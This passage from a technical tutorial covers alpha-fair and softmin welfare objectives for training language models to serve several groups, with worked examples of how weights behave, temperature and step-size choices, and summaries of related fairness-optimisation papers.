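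In the theorem for ordinary batches, the batch size does not depend on the curvature, so a large curvature increases the final error instead. These bounds are worst-case, and a group whose utility is far above δ adds much less error than they allow. But an alpha-fair objective is meant to help the groups with the lowest utilities, and their weights are the hardest to estimate.

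## What goes wrong when alpha is large

A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group might set α to 5 or 10, because the objective approaches maximin as α grows. Training often goes badly at such values, for several reasons that need different remedies. The groups' weights can be too small or too large relative to the KL penalty, or one group can have almost all the influence. The weights can also be mostly sampling noise, or change so quickly that the policy overshoots.

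### Weights that vanish or explode

In the alpha-fair sum, a group's weight is $w_g U_g^{-\alpha}$. As α grows, the weight tends to zero if the group's utility $U_g$ is above one and to infinity if $U_g$ is below one, so the outcome depends on the reward model's units.

Suppose we multiply the rewards and β in the running example by ten, so that A is worth 10 and 3 to the two groups, B is worth 2 and 6, and β is 1. At α = 5 with population weights of one, the uniform policy gives utilities of 6 and 4.5 and group weights of 0.00013 and 0.00054. The blended rewards of A and B then differ by only 0.0006. With β = 1, that difference is far too small to move the policy from the reference, $p = 0.50$. In the original units, the solution is $p = 0.455$.

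These two answers are close only because the uniform reference happens to be near the fair policy. The table adds a reference policy that answers A 90 per cent of the time. The power mean uses population weights of one half.

| Objective at α = 5 | Reference $p$ | Best $p$, original units | Best $p$, rewards and β × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-fair sum | 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| Power mean | 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
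| Alpha-fair sum | 0.9 | 0.457 | 0.899 |
| Power mean | 0.9 | 0.567 | 0.567 |

With the 90 per cent reference, changing the units lowers group 2's utility from 0.46 to a third (both in the original units), even though α = 5 should strongly favour that group. This happens because the new units make the effective KL penalty $10^5$ times as strong.

When utilities are below one, the weights become very large and the penalty has almost no effect. In the original units, with the 90 per cent reference, raising β tenfold moves $p$ only from 0.46 to 0.47. The developer then has almost no control over how far the policy drifts from text that the reward models can score reliably.

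The power mean avoids both faults because its weights depend only on the ratios of the utilities to $M_\alpha$. For α above 1 they also have an upper limit. The sum inside the power mean is at least as large as any one of its terms, so $M_\alpha \le w_g^{-1/(\alpha-1)}U_g$, and therefore

$$\lambda_g = w_g\left(\frac{M_\alpha}{U_g}\right)^{\alpha} \le w_g^{-1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

For two groups of equal size, a group's weight cannot exceed 2 at α = 2 or 1.19 at α = 5, however badly the policy serves that group.

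Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, gives a more general argument for the power mean. The standard axioms of welfare economics restrict how a welfare function ranks lists of utilities but leave its units open. Only the power mean remains if we also require that doubling every utility doubles welfare and that welfare equals one when every utility equals one. Cousins objects that the scale and units of the additive form vary greatly with the exponent, so the same error in welfare means something different at each α.

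When the weights vanish, the training logs show the KL divergence from the reference staying near zero and no group's utility changing. When they explode, the divergence climbs quickly, gradient clipping shortens nearly every update, and changing β has little effect. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, can hide vanishing weights because the parameters keep moving at a normal speed, even though the KL penalty sets the direction. A more reliable test is to multiply the rewards and β by ten and train again. If the final policy changes, the scale of the weights is causing the problem.

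### Groups that lose their influence

The power mean leaves the ratio between two groups' weights unchanged. With utilities of 1 and 0.3, group 2's weight is still 412 times group 1's at α = 5. A developer who chooses a large α wants some of this imbalance, since a nearly maximin policy should accept large losses for the better-off group to help the worse-off one. But the objective also gives very little weight to improvements for group 1 that would not hurt group 2.

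Suppose a rare prompt has two answers that are equally good for group 2 but worth 1 and 0.2 to group 1. The prompt is too rare to affect the groups' overall utilities of 1 and 0.3. The table shows how often the model gives the answer group 1 prefers, using the power mean, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference.

| α | Group 1's weight | Better answer for group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.274 | 90% |
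| 2 | 0.107 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.0029 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 0.0000064 | 50.0% |

At α = 10, the model gives the better answer only about half the time, even though no one would lose if it always did so. Adding a small share of the plain average to the objective helps, while changing the units of the rewards doesn't. If the objective is 90 per cent power mean and 10 per cent average, group 1's weight can't fall below 0.05, and the model gives the better answer 60 per cent of the time at α = 10.

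With more groups, the loss of influence is more gradual. Take ten groups of equal size, one with a utility of 0.3 and nine with 0.6. The nine better-off groups hold 82 per cent of the total weight at α = 1, 69 per cent at α = 2, 22 per cent at α = 5 and less than 1 per cent at α = 10. A developer can track this with the effective number of groups,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_g \lambda_g\right)^2}{\sum_g \lambda_g^2},$$

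which equals the number of groups when all the weights are equal and one when a single group has all the weight. In this example it is 9.3 at α = 1, 6.8 at α = 2, 1.6 at α = 5 and 1.02 at α = 10.

When this number is close to one, a batch of responses is useful only if the worst-off group's reward model scores some of them higher than others. If it gives every response the same low score, training stalls even though the other groups could still gain. In the logs, one group's weight is then close to the sum of all the weights, while the other groups' utilities stay flat or drift down.

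### Noise in the weights

A small relative error in a group's estimated utility causes a relative error about α times as large in its weight, because the weight is $U^{-\alpha}$, whose logarithm is $-\alpha\log U$. When the running example's policy has $p = 0.8$, group 2's utility is 0.36. Estimating it from nine responses gives a standard error of 0.04, or 11 per cent of the utility.

The table shows how this affects the plug-in weight. The bias values use the approximation from the previous section, $\frac{\alpha(\alpha+1)}{2}$ times the squared relative error of the utility. The last two columns give the estimated weight as a multiple of the correct one when the utility estimate is one standard error too low or too high.

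| α | Relative error of the weight | Upward bias | Estimate of 0.32 | Estimate of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 22% | 4% | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 56% | 19% | 1.80 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 111% | 68% | 3.25 | 0.35 |

At α = 10, group 2's weight can differ by a factor of nine between two ordinary batches from the same policy. Bringing its relative error back to 11 per cent would take 900 responses instead of nine. The approximations are also too optimistic here, because they hold only for small errors. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution with the same spread, the bias at α = 10 is 96 per cent.

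More groups make the problem worse, because the group with the lowest estimate gets the most weight. Suppose ten groups all have a true utility of 0.36, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. The lowest of the ten estimates will be around 0.30, which at α = 10 gives that group about six times its correct weight. In the next batch, a different group will probably have the lowest estimate, so the policy keeps changing direction to help groups that are no worse off than the rest.

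The power mean doesn't remove this noise and can hide it. For α above 1, its weights are bounded, which limits how much an error in one utility can change $M_\alpha$. The logged welfare may therefore look steady while the weights fluctuate sharply.

Welfare itself can be harder to estimate at α = 1. Cousins considers one group that always gets a reward of 1 and another that rarely gets 1 and otherwise gets 0. If the second group gets its reward once in 10,000 responses and has a population weight of 0.1, welfare is $0.0001^{0.1} \approx 0.40$. But about nine in ten batches of 1,000 responses contain no reward for that group, so the welfare estimated from those batches is zero. Cousins proves that no fixed number of samples is enough for every case of this kind.

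Sampling more responses reduces the noise in $\hat U_g$ but can't correct errors in a reward model fitted to too little data. An experiment by Cousins illustrates the risk with a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Cousins trained it to minimize a power mean of five racial groups' losses, with exponents from 1 to 32. A higher exponent gives more weight to groups with high losses, much as a higher α gives more weight to groups with low utilities.

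As the exponent rose, the Black group, with 9.6 per cent of the data, improved most at first. At higher exponents, the Native American group, with 1 per cent, improved sharply. But overfitting also grew, especially in small groups, so part of the improvement in training did not carry over to new data. A language model's developer runs a similar risk when the worst-off group also has the fewest comparisons.

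Noisy weights jump from batch to batch while the utilities change slowly. To confirm that noise is the cause, the developer can freeze the policy, draw several batches and compare the weights. If the weights vary as much as they did during training, the cause is noise, and batches four times as large should roughly halve the variation.

### Weights that switch near a tie

Exact utilities would not solve every problem. With two groups of equal size, group 2's share of the total weight is

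$$\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2} = \frac{1}{1+(U_2/U_1)^{\alpha}}.$$

At α = 2, group 2's share rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the ratio of group 1's utility to group 2's rises from 1/3 to 3. At α = 10, the same rise happens as the ratio goes from 0.80 to 1.25, and at α = 100, from 0.98 to 1.02. The table gives group 2's share in the running example near $p = 4/11$, where the two utilities are equal.

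| $p$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | α = 2 | α = 10 | α = 100 | α = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.480 | 0.495 | 48% | 42% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.36 | 0.488 | 0.492 | 50% | 48% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.37 | 0.496 | 0.489 | 51% | 54% | 81% | 100% |
| 0.38 | 0.504 | 0.486 | 52% | 59% | 97% | 100% |

In the maximin limit, the objective has a kink at $p = 4/11$, where the two groups' utilities are equal. Its slope is 0.8 just below that point and −0.3 just above, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the policy approaches the optimum, and steps of constant size keep jumping across it. Noise makes this worse because the groups' utilities differ by less than 0.02 in each row of the table, so a standard error of 0.04 is enough to change which group appears worse off.

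For finite α, the curvature of the objective measures how quickly its gradient changes. With a population weight of one, each term of the alpha-fair sum has second derivative $-\alpha U^{-\alpha-1}$. At a utility of 0.5, its size is 16 at α = 2 and 20,480 at α = 10. For the power mean of two equal groups with utility $U$, the second derivative for a transfer from one to the other is $-\alpha/U$, which grows only in proportion to α. At the same utility, its size is 4 at α = 2 and 20 at α = 10.

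The safe step size reflects this difference. The table gives the largest step $s$ for which a damped solver's errors shrink near the solution of the running example, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference.

| α | Alpha-fair sum | Power mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.0056 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 0.17 |

Most of the collapse in the first column comes from exploding weights, which the power mean avoids. The decline in the second column comes from approaching the kink, and changing the units can't remove it.

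Experiments with a close relative of the softmin show a similar pattern. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) weights losses exponentially, with a parameter called the tilt that moves the objective from the average loss towards the largest loss. When the tilt is large, the curvature near the solution grows in proportion to it, and training converges more slowly. Far from the solution, the step size may have to be much smaller. A convergence proof in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) uses a step size that shrinks exponentially with the product of the tilt and the range of the losses.

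Greater curvature also makes an incorrect gradient more harmful. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (2019) tests this in a simulated mobile network at α = 2. An algorithm that used the gradient of the joint objective did better than choosing users at random, but a standard policy gradient and a deep Q-network that treated each step's fairness score as an ordinary reward did not. The paper attributes the standard policy gradient's failure to a linear approximation that is less accurate at α = 2 than at α = 1.

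When the weights switch too fast, the groups take turns being worst off. Their utilities oscillate in opposite directions, and each group's weight peaks when its utility is lowest. Smaller steps reduce these swings, while larger batches reduce only the part due to noise.

### Tests with alpha-fair HATRPO and HAPPO

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* reports problems at values of α only slightly above 1. The paper adapts two algorithms for training teams of agents, HATRPO and HAPPO, which limit how far each agent's policy can move in one update. Each agent has its own policy and reward, but all maximize the same alpha-fair objective. Agent $i$'s utility is $\nu + V_i(s_0)$, where $V_i(s_0)$ is its expected return from the starting state $s_0$ and $\nu$ is a small constant that keeps the utility positive. The objective averages welfare over starting states, so each starting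 state has its own weights, as each prompt does in per-prompt welfare.

The training signal for a joint action $a$ in state $s$ is a utility-weighted advantage,

$$A_F(s,a) = \sum_i \frac{A_i(s,a)}{(\nu+V_i(s_0))^{\alpha}},$$

where $A_i$ is agent $i$'s ordinary advantage. The paper proves that a new policy improves welfare by at least the expected value of this signal minus $C$ times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. The constant is

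$$C=\frac{4n}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\alpha\,\nu^{-1-\alpha}A_{\max}^2+\gamma\,\nu^{-\alpha}A_{\max}\Big),$$

with $n$ agents, a discount factor γ for later rewards, and $A_{\max}$ as the size of the largest advantage.

The factor $\alpha\nu^{-1-\alpha}$ is the steepest slope the weight formula can have. For ν = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, it is 16 at α = 0.5, 100 at α = 1 and 474 at α = 1.5. The guarantee therefore allows only tiny updates at high α. The practical algorithms limit each update without calculating $C$. HATRPO caps the average KL divergence of each update, and HAPPO clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities.

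The paper reports tests of both algorithms at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in two games about shared resources. In Common Harvest, agents collect apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby. In CleanUp, apples grow only while the river is clean enough, so some agents must spend time cleaning while others eat. The tests measured the total number of apples eaten and the Gini index, which is higher when the agents' shares are more unequal.

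In Common Harvest, the fair algorithms collected slightly more apples than the versions that maximize total reward, and shared them more equally. A higher α generally made the shares more equal, except for HAPPO at α = 1.5, which the paper attributes to difficult tuning. In CleanUp, a higher α again made the shares more equal, but the gain in total apples was minimal, and HAPPO had large drops in apples collected during training at α = 1.5. An earlier method based on α = 1, which has no comparable guarantee, matched the new HATRPO in Common Harvest and appeared better than both new algorithms in CleanUp.

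While tuning the algorithms, the researchers found that performance dropped significantly when α was above 1. They explain that agents doing better than average lose their weight in the objective, so training depends on the weakest learners. If those agents explore badly or get stuck, the gradients become volatile. Smaller updates partly solved the problem. For HATRPO in CleanUp, they capped the KL divergence at 0.005 for α = 0.5 and 1, and at 0.0005 for α = 1.5.

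Vanishing or exploding weights probably don't explain the trouble with HATRPO, because HATRPO rescales each update to fit the KL cap, so multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the update unchanged. Lost influence, noise and fast-changing weights all remain possible causes. The published curves show apples, inequality and the agents' behaviour but not the weights, so they don't show which of these is responsible. The shaded bands show the range within a moving window, not the variation between independent runs, so small differences in results between values of α may be due to chance.

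A large α does not always do serious damage. In Ban and Ji's experiments on indoor scenes with three tasks, their method, FairGrad, beat separately trained networks by an average of 2.8 per cent at α = 1, 5.0 per cent at α = 2, 3.0 per cent at α = 5 and 1.0 per cent at α = 10. Training on an equally weighted sum of losses did 5.6 per cent worse than separate networks. But FairGrad applies α to each task's rate of progress, so these results are only weak evidence about weights based on utility levels.

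The results from the two games support using utility-weighted updates at moderate α, and they suggest that a developer who raises α should also shrink the updates. They don't show that language models will have trouble above α = 1, because the effect of α depends on how far apart the utilities are. An agent in CleanUp that gets no apples has a utility of 0.1. If another agent has a utility of 10, the first agent's weight is 1,000 times the other's at α = 1.5. If a language model gives two groups utilities of 0.6 and 0.45, the second group's weight is only about 1.5 times the first's at the same α.

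Each agent in these games learns its own policy, whereas a language model is a single policy that serves every group, and a KL penalty usually keeps it close to a capable starting model. But a language model can have a similar exploration problem. If it almost never writes the kind of answer that the worst-off group wants, the sampled responses rarely contain a signal for that group's large weight to multiply.

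## Replacing the minimum with a softmin

A developer who raises α is usually trying to get close to the maximin rule without its kink. A more direct way is to smooth the minimum itself. The softmin of the group utilities is

$$m_\tau(U) = -\tau\log\sum_g w_g\,e^{-U_g/\tau},$$

where the population weights sum to one and the temperature τ, a positive number, sets how closely the function follows the minimum. Its weights cannot explode, and it accepts negative utilities. But it ranks policies differently from the power mean, and it does nothing about noise in the utility estimates.

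### Weights, bounds and curvature

Differentiating with respect to $U_g$ gives the endogenous weights:

$$\lambda_g = \frac{w_g e^{-U_g/\tau}}{\sum_h w_h e^{-U_h/\tau}}.$$

The softmin weights sum to one at every temperature τ. For two groups with equal population weights and utilities of 1 and 0.3, the softmin weights are 0.198 and 0.802 at τ = 0.5, and 0.0009 and 0.9991 at τ = 0.1.

To see how far the softmin can be from the minimum, let $k$ be the worst-off group. The sum inside the logarithm is at most $e^{-U_k/\tau}$, because no group has a larger exponential and the population weights sum to one. It is at least $w_k e^{-U_k/\tau}$, which is group $k$'s own term. Taking logarithms and multiplying by −τ gives

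$$\min_g U_g \;\le\; m_\tau(U) \;\le\; \min_g U_g + \tau\log\frac{1}{w_{\min}},$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the smallest population weight. At τ = 0.1, utilities of 1 and 0.3 have a softmin of 0.369, which is almost exactly at the upper limit.

By the same bound, a policy that maximizes the softmin has a lowest utility at most $\tau\log(1/w_{\min})$ below the best possible lowest utility. In the running example without a KL penalty, the best $p$ is 0.364 + 0.892τ for τ up to 0.71. Group 2's utility is then 0.27τ below its maximin value, well within the bound of 0.69τ.

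Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, studies the equivalent function for losses, with equal weights. He proves that if the loss is continuous and the sets of possible predictions and targets are compact, the optimal models also converge, to a utilitarian optimum as τ grows and to a maximin optimum as τ shrinks.

A small τ can make the softmin sharply curved. If a change in the policy alters each utility at the rate $v_g$, the second derivative of the softmin is −1/τ times the variance of the $v_g$ under the weights $\lambda_g$. In the running example, the rates are 0.8 and −0.3, so the curvature is at most 0.30/τ. Halving τ halves the bound on the error but doubles the bound on the curvature.

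### An adversary with a KL penalty

Like the power mean, the softmin is the smallest value that an adversary can reach by choosing weights. Here the adversary picks weights $q_g$ that sum to one and pays for moving away from the population weights:

$$m_\tau(U) = \min_q\;\Big[\sum_g q_g U_g + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,w)\Big].$$

To prove this, we rearrange the formula for $\lambda_g$ as $U_g = m_\tau(U) + \tau\log(w_g/\lambda_g)$. Substituting this into the bracket gives $m_\tau(U) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\lambda)$, which is smallest when $q = \lambda$. At a high temperature, the adversary stays near the population weights and the softmin is close to the average, while at a low temperature the penalty is small enough for the adversary to put nearly all the weight on the worst-off group.

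The alpha-fair objectives leave open whether to put the policy's KL penalty inside each utility or outside the welfare function. With the softmin, both placements give the same objective, because subtracting the same amount from every utility lowers the softmin by that amount: $m_\tau(U-\beta D) = m_\tau(U)-\beta D$. Because the weights sum to one, the optimal policy is always a geometric mean of the groups' own optimal policies, with exponents $\lambda_g$.

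### The power mean as a softmin of logarithms

For α above 1, we can write $U_g^{1-\alpha}$ as $e^{-(\alpha-1)\log U_g}$. The logarithm of the power mean is then

$$\log M_\alpha(U) = -\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_g w_g\,e^{-(\alpha-1)\log U_g},$$

which is the softmin of the log utilities at temperature 1/(α − 1). So α = 2 corresponds to a temperature of 1, and α = 11 to a temperature of 0.1. The softmin bound now limits a ratio: with two equal groups at α = 11, the power mean is at most $2^{0.1}$, or 1.07, times the lowest utility.

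This identity suggests a safer way to compute the weights. At α = 10, a group with utility 0.3 has $U_g^{-\alpha}\approx 169{,}000$, but the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can store is 65,504. A group with utility 10 has $10^{-10}$, which the same format rounds to zero. The developer can avoid both failures by working with logarithms:

1. Compute $a_g = \log w_g - \alpha\log U_g$ for each group.
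2. Subtract the largest $a_g$ from all of them.
3. Exponentiate the results and divide by their sum.

For utilities of 1 and 0.3 at α = 10, the $a_g$ are −0.69 and 11.35. Subtracting the larger value from both gives −12.04 and 0, so the normalized weights are 0.000006 and 0.999994. Programmers call this operation a softmax, and APPA uses one to set its group weights.

Normalizing leaves the objective unchanged if the KL penalty is inside each utility. If the penalty is outside the power mean, the total weight matters too, so the developer should compute $\log M_\alpha$ in the same way and use $\lambda_g = w_g\exp(\alpha(\log M_\alpha-\log U_g))$. Normalizing changes the policy if the penalty is outside the alpha-fair sum.

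Working in log space cures only overflow and rounding. The ratio between the groups' weights is still 169,000 to 1.

### Differences instead of ratios

A softmin of the utilities themselves is a different objective from the power mean. The ratio of two groups' weights is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_j} = \frac{w_i}{w_j}\,e^{(U_j-U_i)/\tau},$$

so it depends on the difference between their utilities, whereas the power mean's weights depend on the ratio. Take one pair of groups with utilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and another with 0.8 and 0.9. At τ = 0.1, the softmin gives the worse-off group in either pair 2.7 times the other's weight. The power mean at α = 2 gives it 4 times the weight in the poorer pair and only 1.27 times in the richer one.

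Economists use both formulas to model aversion to risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists exponential and isoelastic utility among the most common choices, and the isoelastic function is the alpha-fair one. Rigobon's version of the softmin describes someone who will be assigned a random place in the population and who dislikes a given spread in losses equally, whatever the average loss.

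Adding a constant to every group's rewards doesn't change the softmin's weights. In the running example, raising all the rewards by 1 made the α = 2 policy utilitarian, but it would leave a softmin policy unchanged. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose rewards have no natural zero.

However, comparisons determine each group's rewards only up to a separate additive constant, and these constants still affect the weights. At τ = 0.1, adding 0.1 to one group's rewards divides its weight relative to the others by 2.7. So the developer still needs to anchor the utilities to a reference policy, but any anchor value $C$, including zero, now gives the same result.

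The softmin is sensitive to the units of reward, so if all the rewards are multiplied by ten, both τ and β must also be multiplied by ten to keep the same policy.

The power mean and the softmin nearly agree when the utilities are close together. Near a common utility $U$, the logarithm of a group's weight ratio changes at the rate α/U for the power mean and 1/τ for the softmin, so the rates match when τ = U/α. The table shows how closely the two objectives agree in the running example with $U = 0.5$, β = 0.1, a uniform reference policy and equal population weights.

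| α | Power mean, best $p$ | Matching τ | Softmin, best $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.5 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.572 | 0.25 | 0.561 |
| 5 | 0.462 | 0.1 | 0.460 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.05 | 0.416 |

The match is worse when the utilities are far apart. If the model always answers A, group 2's weight is 169,000 times group 1's under the alpha-fair objective with α = 10, and 1.2 million times under the softmin with τ = 0.05.

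A single fixed reward cannot replace either maximin or the softmin. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can rank all policies the same way as an objective only if that objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate returns. Maximin meets this condition only if one group is the worst off under every policy. The softmin is also nonlinear, so its weights must change with the policy.

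### Choosing and lowering the temperature

The table shows how temperature affects the running example, again with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy. The third column is the largest amount by which the softmin can exceed the minimum. The last column gives the largest damped step for which errors near the solution shrink.

| τ | Best $p$ | τ log 2 | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | Group 2's weight | Largest step |
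|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.824 | 0.366 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.671 | 0.347 | 0.736 | 0.399 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.532 | 0.139 | 0.625 | 0.441 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.460 | 0.069 | 0.568 | 0.462 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.416 | 0.035 | 0.532 | 0.475 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.386 | 0.014 | 0.508 | 0.484 | 0.77 | 0.076 |
| 0.01 | 0.375 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.77 | 0.040 |

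Lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises group 2's utility by 0.096. Lowering it again to 0.01 adds only 0.025 and shrinks the safe step by a factor of more than seven. If the developer sets τ = 0.05 and takes full steps from the uniform policy, $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.077 and then alternates between about 1.000 and 0.047.

A reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Decide how far the lowest utility may fall short of the maximin value. For a tolerance ε, the target temperature is at most $\varepsilon/\log(1/w_{\min})$. With two equal groups and ε = 0.05, that is 0.072.
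2. Find the lowest temperature that the noise allows. If the difference between two groups' estimated utilities has standard error $s$, a typical error multiplies or divides their weight ratio by $e^{s/\tau}$. Keeping that factor below 2 requires τ of at least $s/\log 2$.
3. Start with τ about equal to the largest gap between the groups' utilities, so that no group's weight relative to another's is more than 2.7 times what their population weights imply.
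4. Train until the policy nearly stops changing, then halve τ, reduce the step size roughly in proportion, and continue from the current policy.
5. Stop at the target from step 1 or the limit from step 2, whichever is higher.

Rigobon found that starting each run from the solution at the previous temperature greatly reduced computation time.

The limits in the first two steps can conflict. With 100 responses at $p = 0.46$, the difference between the two groups' estimated utilities has a standard error of 0.055, so the noise limit is 0.079, above the target of 0.072. About 120 responses would lower the noise limit to the target. The developer should calculate the standard error from the difference in rewards on each response, because both utilities are estimated from the same responses and their errors are therefore not independent.

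### Noise and very low temperatures

With a softmin, the weights are still sensitive to estimation error, especially when τ is small. With the same 100 responses, a typical error changes the weight ratio by a factor of 1.3 at τ = 0.2, 3 at τ = 0.05 and about 240 at τ = 0.01. The estimated softmin is also too low on average, because the function is concave. A softmin can still leave better-off groups with almost no influence. With utilities of 1 and 0.3, group 1 has less than a thousandth of the weight at τ = 0.1.

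*First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trade-off between sharpness and stability in federated learning, where many clients, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their data. Each client corresponds to a group, and a softmax of the clients' losses sets each client's weight.

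Their simplest example has one parameter $x$ and two losses, $x$ and $-x$, so the larger loss is $|x|$ and the best choice is zero. With step size η, each update is

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\tanh(x/\tau).$$

If η/τ is at most 1, $x$ moves smoothly to zero. If the ratio is between 1 and 2, $x$ overshoots but still converges. Above 2, $x$ ends up alternating forever between two points on opposite sides of zero. The accuracy theorem also requires η/τ to be at least 0.35 here, so the recommended temperature is between one and about 2.9 times the step size. Lowering τ therefore requires lowering η.

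The permanent cycle does limited harm, because each of its two points is less than half a step from zero and their average is exactly zero. The theorem concerns the average of the parameters over training, so it sets no lower limit on the temperature τ. It requires only that τ be at most $\varepsilon'/(2\log n)$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $\varepsilon'$ is the part of the error that comes from optimization.

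The theorem also shows that noise in the estimated losses, and so in the weights, adds an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size and does not grow as τ falls. This is probably because noise mostly misorders clients whose losses are nearly equal, and favouring the wrong one then does little harm. But the proof requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have, and the total number of samples is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The $\varepsilon^{-2}$ result for alpha-fair welfare assumes a fixed degree of smoothness, whereas here the function becomes less smooth as the required accuracy rises.

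An update that uses only some of the clients may leave out the worst-off one. For a small sample of $m$ clients, this adds an error of order $1/m$ if enough clients have losses near the maximum. A developer who scores each batch with only a few groups' reward models would face the same problem.

In a test on breast-cancer data, Luo and colleagues used a step size of 0.5 and 1/τ = 6,400, far beyond the stability limit of the simple example, and still met their constraint on the worst client's loss. This is weak evidence that such sharpness is safe in general, because they had divided the data among the 20 clients at random. Nearly the same model was therefore best for every client, and switching between clients did little harm.

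A harder test used ten simulated carts that balance poles under the gravity of Earth, Mars or Jupiter. In the worst case, the softmax method had 307 safety violations and a method that optimizes the average had 379. Each figure had a standard deviation of about 25 over five runs. The worst-case return was 70 for the softmax method and 61 for the other, but the standard deviations were close to 70, so the test shows an advantage only in safety.

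### Smoothed worst-case objectives in practice

Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, lower the temperature automatically while training robots. Tchebycheff methods choose an ideal score for each objective and minimize the largest weighted shortfall from it. With equal weights and equal ideal scores, this is the maximin rule. The smooth version replaces the largest shortfall with a log-sum-exp, so the objective becomes

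$$-\tau\log\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i(z_i-r_i)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the return on objective $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $z_i = 1.05$ is the ideal score. The preference weight $w_i$ multiplies the shortfall inside the exponential, whereas a population weight multiplies the exponential itself.

The schedule lowers τ steadily from 10 to 0.05. At each update, the algorithm checks what share of objective pairs have gradients that point in opposing directions. If more than 40 per cent do, it raises τ until the conflict subsides. To give every objective a minimum weight, it divides 15 per cent of the total weight equally among them, which is equivalent to mixing a little of the plain average into the softmin.

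In the main test, a robot had to find objects, avoid exposed areas and explore. The measure was hypervolume, the volume of score combinations that the robot's results match or beat, averaged over eight sets of preferences and five runs. The full system scored 0.291, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum of the objectives and 0.122 for the unsmoothed Tchebycheff method. The table shows the results at fixed temperatures.

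| τ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Tchebycheff alone | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.192 | 0.200 |
| Full system with τ fixed | 0.276 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.262 |

The first row supports the warning about low temperatures, since performance fell steadily as the objective got sharper. The second row gives little support to the adaptive schedule, since a fixed τ of 5 did as well. At that temperature, the softmax weights of any two objectives differ by at most about 18 per cent. Removing the check for conflicting gradients gave 0.295, and raising the floor to 80 per cent gave 0.291.

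Most of the improvement came from removing the conflicting parts of the objectives' gradients before adding them up to update the policy. Without that step, the score fell to 0.187. The system uses the softmin weights only to train the critic, which predicts future rewards. Hypervolume also increases with good results on any objective, so it doesn't measure how the worst-served one fared.

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, use smoothed worst-case weights to update a language model's policy. They add small sets of parameters, called experts, to one base model, each suited to a particular mix of objectives. Small networks called routers set how much each expert contributes. They train each router to maximize the smallest weighted reward, measured from a reference point. During training, they learn the objectives' weights,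 smooth them, and use them to combine the objectives' advantages in each update.

In their comparison, training a model on a linear combination of rewards often pushed it towards serving one objective almost exclusively, and training sometimes became unstable or collapsed. Training with the smoothed worst-case objective stayed stable. The evidence is a plot of the trade-off curves.

The system's scores on HelpSteer, a dataset that rates responses on five qualities, are consistent with better protection of the weakest objective. With equal preferences, its lowest score was 42.8, for complexity, compared with 41.1 for the best of three alternatives, a method that writes the desired rewards into the prompt. The system also had a higher average over all five qualities, 62.1 to 61.1. When the preferences favoured complexity and verbosity more strongly, the alternative scored higher on complexity,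 44.0 to 43.2. These differences could be due to the experts as easily as to the training objective.

The softmin's effect also depends on whose utilities enter it. Rigobon applied it to individuals' losses in five datasets. With a simple classifier, a lower temperature clearly reduced the worst individual loss in two of them but raised the average loss. In a dataset of arrest records, protecting the worst-off individual made racial groups more equal, but partly by making groups worse off. Both the average loss across groups and the worst group's loss rose.

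### Clipped weights and learned weights

Capping each alpha-fair weight is a simpler fix, but it can defeat the purpose of a large α. Groups whose utilities are low enough to reach the cap all get the same weight per unit of population, so the objective is utilitarian among them. At α = 10, a cap of 100 applies to every utility below 0.63. In the running example with unit population weights and no KL penalty, this cap raises the best $p$ from 0.408 to 0.620 and lowers group 2's utility from 0.477 to 0.414, slightly below its value at α = 2 without a cap.

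An adversary can also learn the weights gradually. A common version of mirror descent, the kind of method that Li and colleagues use, starts from the population weights and multiplies each one by $e^{-\eta U_g}$ in every round, then rescales them to sum to one. After $T$ rounds,

$$q_g \propto w_g\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_g^{(t)}\Big).$$

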